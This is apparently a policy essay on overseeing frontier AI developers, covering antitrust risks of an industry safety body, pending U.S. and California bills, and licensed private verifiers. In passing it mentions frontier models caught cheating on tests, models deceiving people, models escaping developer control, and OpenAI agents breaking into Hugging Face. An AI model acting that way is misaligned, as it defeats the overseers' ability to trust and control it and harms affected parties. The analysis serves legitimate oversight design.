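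Executives do not make an agreement just by publicly favouring the same thing, and companies may lawfully ask governments for rules that restrict them all. A conditional offer to competitors is riskier. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had described its pricing plans on an earnings call in terms the agency read as inviting its only rival to collude. A developer that said it would stop training large models if two named competitors did the same would run a similar risk.

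If the three members of the Standards Authority voted, without a supervisor, to train nothing larger than their current models for six months, they would be competitors agreeing to limit what they produce. They would argue that safety required it, but the engineers' case suggests that judges would be unsympathetic. They would also have a financial motive that is hard to separate from the safety one, because computing is so expensive that slowing down together could save them all a great deal of money. The pause might not last, because a court would be unlikely to enforce an illegal agreement against a member that resumed training.

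Encouragement from the White House task force would change little. If officials praised the pause without ordering it, the companies would be in roughly the same position as the oil companies in 1940 and 1973.

An order from the supervisor would remove most of these problems. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor could demand a rule that stops training when a model fails a specified test, and each developer would then be obeying a law. But no statute gives a supervisor this power. The June export controls cut off customers' access to Anthropic's best models without stopping anyone from training new ones. The supervisor would also answer to a president who calls the warnings hoaxes.

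Before any order came, the association's staff could still design the tests and propose the score that should trigger a halt, so that a later government could act within weeks. Each company could also announce what it would do if its own model failed, and others could copy the promise as long as each decided independently.

### The cartel charge

The day after Amodei's call, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, published *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but complains that a few dominant American companies want governments to relax competition rules so that those companies can write the standards and decide how fast the technology moves. He calls this a cartel. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, made a similar charge in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026), though he also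 called coordinating on safety "a very hard problem".

Gomez's best example is the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC gave official status to three of them without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still three. Gomez omits that the SEC admitted a few others in the 1980s and early 1990s, which then disappeared in mergers. Congress made the criteria public in 2006, and several small agencies qualified, but the big three still issue most ratings. Unpublished criteria were therefore only part of the problem, and publishing the criteria for AI auditors would not guarantee much competition among them.

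He has a commercial interest too. In June he warned that renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk (Nolan, 2026). Cohere sells models that banks and governments can run on their own systems, so it gains when customers distrust the big American laboratories. It might also gain from a slowdown, which would give smaller developers time to catch up. This is the strongest reply to the cartel charge, since cartels don't usually help their members' rivals. But the reply works only if the slowdown binds the leaders alone, so it would not apply to a testing rule that bound every developer.

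Other replies concern who makes the rules. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer to help set standards, but adding governments and civil society to the process and making the results enforceable. Thomas relies on his board's independent majority and on the supervisor. Neither plan fully answers Gomez's charge. Under Thomas's plan, a Canadian company whose models crossed the threshold would have to follow the rules without a vote. Thomas points out that foreign companies already list their shares in New York under rules they had no part in writing. The charge applies much more to the Standards Authority, which would start with three large competitors and no supervisor.

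### Telling a safety rule from a barrier to entry

A rule can reduce a real danger and still keep newcomers out, so the developers' motives are a poor guide to its effects. Its cost to small companies is easier to check. Suppose a set of tests costs $5 million, again an invented figure. That is 0.1 percent of the spending of a developer that puts $5 billion into a model, but 5 percent for a start-up that spends $100 million. Thomas argues that the costs of participation are trivial beside the cost of frontier-scale computing, but this is true only for companies that spend at that scale. A compulsory month of waiting is also harder on a start-up, which may have nothing else to sell, while a large developer keeps selling its previous model. Paying for the tests out of Thomas's levy on computing would remove the expense but not the wait. The association could shorten the wait by testing small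 developers' models first.

The rule should also depend on a measured risk. If models are held back only when they give substantial help with a pathogen, and only until their safeguards work, the rule restricts only dangerous models. A six-month pause for everyone applies whatever the models can do, so it looks much more like a cartel. Some supporters of a pause would answer that nobody can yet measure the risks that worry them most. If they are right, the decision depends on a judgment about how much uncertainty the public should accept, which is a good reason to leave it to a government.

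Safety standards should set a minimum that any member can exceed. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. All three could make cleaner cars than the law required. AI developers could collude in the same way by agreeing to run no safety tests beyond the association's.

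Outside participation matters because trade associations have a poor record when only insiders take part. According to American comments to Japan's Fair Trade Commission, published by the US Department of Justice, trade associations committed a third of the violations the commission uncovered over a decade. But open membership is not a complete safeguard. In 1980, a private association that writes the model electrical code was about to approve plastic conduit, a pipe that protects electrical wiring. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and attend the annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury later awarded a plastic conduit maker $3.8 million, which the law tripled, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. An AI association would do better to let anyone comment on a draft rule, require its board to answer objections in public, and bar companies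 that the rule would help or hurt from voting on it.

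## Government agencies and competing private verifiers as alternatives

A government regulator would avoid both the antitrust problem and the lawsuits over whether a private body may hold public power. If Congress could build a competent one, there would be much less reason to want an industry association. Thomas doubts that Congress could, because he expects it to deny an agency both market salaries and fast procedures. The government could also license private verifiers, which would compete to check developers.

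### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against that draft within hours.

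Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification. The bill applies to a developer as soon as it starts such a training run, which closes the gap in Thomas's wording. A developer's duties then grow with its size, as the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* explains:

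| Developer | Size | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | The same, plus a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
| Very large | $5 billion and $10 billion | The same, plus continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

About five companies would be in the top group. The spending figures matter because the June draft counted only revenue, so a well-funded start-up with no products could have trained frontier models without owing anything.

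The bill would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this person, while the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. It treats this as a drafting quirk. It also notes that the bill never mentions CAISI, the department's testing office, whose director would have had the job under the June draft. If the new office had to start without CAISI's testers, it would be slow to become useful.

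Obernolte and Trahan revised the bill in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from a website on risk management, reports that the new version would create an Office of AI Security and guarantee verifiers a place inside the companies. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, including cases where a model deceives people. The update also adds civil penalties for near misses. If those penalties apply to the near miss itself rather than to hiding it, they will encourage companies to stay silent, which the nuclear industry's confidential reports were meant to prevent.

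The SAFE AI Act has different sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who published an outline on November 19 and a draft text on December 2. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and create emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, stressed that the bill brings in outsiders to check the companies' work. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

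Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of a package on frontier model development, according to Targeted News Service. The act's title fits what he wrote in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted a law to require them everywhere. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that other senators were negotiating a draft in September that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

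None of these bills is close to taking effect. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and a second committee also has jurisdiction over it. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but after a bill passed, an office would still need months to hire staff and write its first rules, so having a working federal regulator before 2028 would be quick.

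### When officials could stop a model

Of these bills, a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is the most specific about what officials would have to show before they could block a release. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

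Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He has a point, since officials restricted Anthropic's models in June without such proof. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

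A threshold stated in deaths is also hard to apply before a release, because tests don't measure deaths. Suppose a study finds that a model raises a novice's chance of completing one step towards a pathogen from 5 percent to 15 percent. Nobody could say whether that makes 50 deaths imminent, and the developer's lawyers could argue about it for months while customers used the model. The SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" has the same problem, and Bureau of AI objects that the phrase describes a judgment rather than a measurement.

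A certificate system largely avoids the problem, because the developer has to prove its case first. Emergency powers would still be useful for models already on the market or inside the company.

Deadlines can undo a government check on models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that would require every developer to submit its model to CAISI before release. CAISI could not block the model, though, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The paper notes that such a check is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. A company that wanted a weak check could get one by lobbying for a small CAISI budget, which attracts less attention than lobbying against a safety test.

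### Salaries and procedures

Thomas is right that the government's pay scale is a handicap, and Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier systems. But the sums are small. Fifty engineers at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year would cost about half a percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Congress already lets the SEC and the federal bank regulators pay more than most agencies can, though nowhere near $1 million.

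The British government's AI Security Institute is a better counterexample. Its staff are public servants, and they uncovered the cheating in frontier models without any legal right to demand access to them. An agency with that right could presumably learn more. It could also use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, which an association's employees could see only with security clearances.

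The small number of developers also favors a government agency. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

Thomas compares the speed of an agency's procedures with that of an association's but leaves out the supervisor's procedures. An agency normally publishes a draft rule, takes comments, answers them and then defends the result in court. A supervised association drafts a rule itself and then sends it through much of the same process, which is how FINRA's rule on high-risk brokers took almost 27 months. An association should be faster at changing the details of a test that a rule already requires. An agency could do something similar by keeping the rule short and updating the tests through guidance, but a company could sue, arguing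 that the new test was really a new rule.

Officials can act very fast when they have no procedure to follow. In the summer, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners because the government asked it to. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration then gave the company a "green light" for a broad launch on July 8, with no statute behind either decision. Five Democratic senators complained in August that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They objected to not knowing how the government judged models, not to the review itself, and the slow procedures Thomas dislikes exist partly to address that complaint.

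An agency would cover more developers than a voluntary association, because a statute would bind Meta and SpaceXAI whether or not they agreed. It would do no better with Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Its weakest point is independence from the White House, because the president could dismiss the head of a Commerce Department office at will. The same department also promotes the American AI industry. Someone worried mainly about developers capturing a regulator might accept that risk, but someone worried mainly about presidential interference probably would not.

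### A market of verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system they call regulatory markets. The government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government supervises them instead of the companies.

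Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes the arrangement voluntary. A developer could choose to put itself under a private body that the government has authorised. If the body certified that the developer had met a heightened standard of care, courts could not hold the developer liable when customers misused its models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wants several bodies because nobody yet knows which approach to oversight works best. (He has since joined OpenAI.)

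One of Ball's better arguments is that private verifiers should certify the company, including its security, research practices and internal models, because developers adjust their models almost weekly. That scope would have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The liability shield is a weaker idea. It helps only companies that fear lawsuits, and Thomas's point about bankruptcy applies to the worst cases. The shield also covers only misuse by customers, so a developer worried mainly about accidents like the Hugging Face break-in would gain little by opting in.

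The federal version is compulsory for the largest companies. Under the June draft, the government would set the acceptable level of risk, and verifiers, called independent verification organisations, would monitor developers and report to CAISI at least twice a year. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece that favours the idea, explains that a state or federal attorney general could go to court if a verifier found a product too dangerous. It compares verification to a crash test, but a developer might look for a more lenient verifier, whereas car makers can't easily find an easier crash test.

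### How developers could shop for leniency

A verifier that fails a client's model may lose the client. Suppose that each client pays the same fee and leaves after a bad verdict, and that the government revokes the licence of any verifier it catches passing an unsafe model. A verifier with *n* clients then loses one client if it fails an unsafe model, and all *n* if it passes the model and is caught. Failing the model is more profitable only when the chance of getting caught is above 1/*n*.

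To deter leniency, the government would have to catch more than one in ten lenient verdicts from a verifier with ten clients, and more than half from a verifier with two. If a verifier has only one client, no rate of detection is high enough. The top group in the FRONTIER Act has about five companies, so if three verifiers shared them, at least one would have a single client. Competition, the supposed advantage of this approach, makes the problem worse here by dividing a tiny market.

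This is a crude model. Real verifiers care about their reputations and might go to prison for fraud. They might also earn fees from smaller developers, which would need yearly audits. But credit-rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and they still gave inflated ratings to mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit the verifiers and withdraw the licences of bad ones. This is sensible for ordinary harms, because an official can compare accident rates among the customers of different private regulators. It is much harder for catastrophes. A lenient verifier and a strict one might each pass twenty models without any disaster, so the government would have to judge their methods or repeat some of their tests. Either requires the kind of expert officials that Thomas thinks Congress won't pay for, though perhaps a dozen of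 them instead of fifty. The FRONTIER Act would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, check auditors' independence every year. The office is good at finding conflicts of interest, but it doesn't test AI models.

A better remedy might be to take the choice of verifier away from the developer. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories in one group were randomly assigned an auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard than auditors whom factories chose and paid, and the factories then cut their pollution. Smoke is easier to measure than a model's ability to deceive, and the experiment changed several things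 at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. Still, it is the most direct evidence on this question. Random assignment would restrict Ball's competition on price and method, but verifiers could still compete for licences.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could still pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would rule out a bonus for a passing result, but it would not stop a developer from hiring a different evaluator the next year.

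The other condition is access. Lorica writes that Anthropic has already given METR researchers access like that of employees, which shows that a developer can accept this level of outside access. But Anthropic can withdraw it. The revised FRONTIER Act would make such access a right, which may matter more than any of the Act's penalties.

### What the states already require

California passed the first frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. Large developers must publish how they manage the gravest risks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would not worry a company that stood to gain hundreds of millions from an early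 launch.

New York and Illinois followed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the three laws all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and considers this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Only Illinois requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has a law on verifiers, but it imposes no duties. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest state bills failed and those that resembled existing industry practice became law, so these laws probably changed companies' behaviour less than their number suggests.

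The first year of SB 53 produced little public evidence on how well it works. Companies report incidents to the state in confidence, and the first public summary is not due until 2027. Most of what outsiders know about the summer's incidents came from OpenAI, the victims and independent researchers. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the law a critical first step but want California to build capacity for outside testing and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the people who worked on the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports, which suggests that the pool of experts is small.

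California recently passed one law to create independent verification organisations and another to set up a register of AI auditors. Bureau of AI reports that on November 18 the state recommended its own baseline safety standards, independent testing from training onwards, and a power to shut down a model in an emergency. The governor-elect has said he will work on these recommendations with the legislature from January. A new bill, the ASSURE Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

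Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on them (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Supporters of the FRONTIER Act first presented it as a replacement for what one sponsor called a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*), but the November version, like the SAFE AI Act, would set a federal minimum for the states.

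### Combining them

An association could draft the tests while an agency runs them and decides on each release. The developers' engineers know best how a model might fail, and outsiders can criticize a published draft. Officials would make the release decisions alone, because those are the decisions that put a company's money at stake. The agency would need perhaps fifty testers, and the association would have no power that a court could object to. The agency should also be able to add tests the association never proposed and keep some of them secret from the engineers who drafted the rest. If the agency missed a deadline, it could take one extension and publish the reason, instead of letting the model through.

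The nuclear industry combines private and government oversight more loosely, with INPO inspecting plants privately and the NRC able to close a reactor. An AI association could carry out inspections like INPO's without any statute, and it could learn of problems that no rule covers. But it would not yet have an agency like the NRC behind it, and the Peach Bottom case showed how much INPO needed that backing.

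Private verifiers could fill part of the gap if a government, rather than the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, licensed them and assigned them to companies. The association would be more useful for sharing what the verifiers learn, since each would see inside only one or two developers. Ball notes that developers risk breaking antitrust law if they share such information among themselves, and he would have a third party share it.

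Until Congress acts, only a state could license anyone. California is the obvious candidate because it has most of the leading developers' headquarters, a year of incident reports and a new law on verifiers. It would have the same trouble hiring engineers as the federal government. It would also have to review the private bodies' decisions, because under the Supreme Court's ruling on North Carolina's dental board, those bodies have no protection from antitrust suits if the state merely signs the licence.
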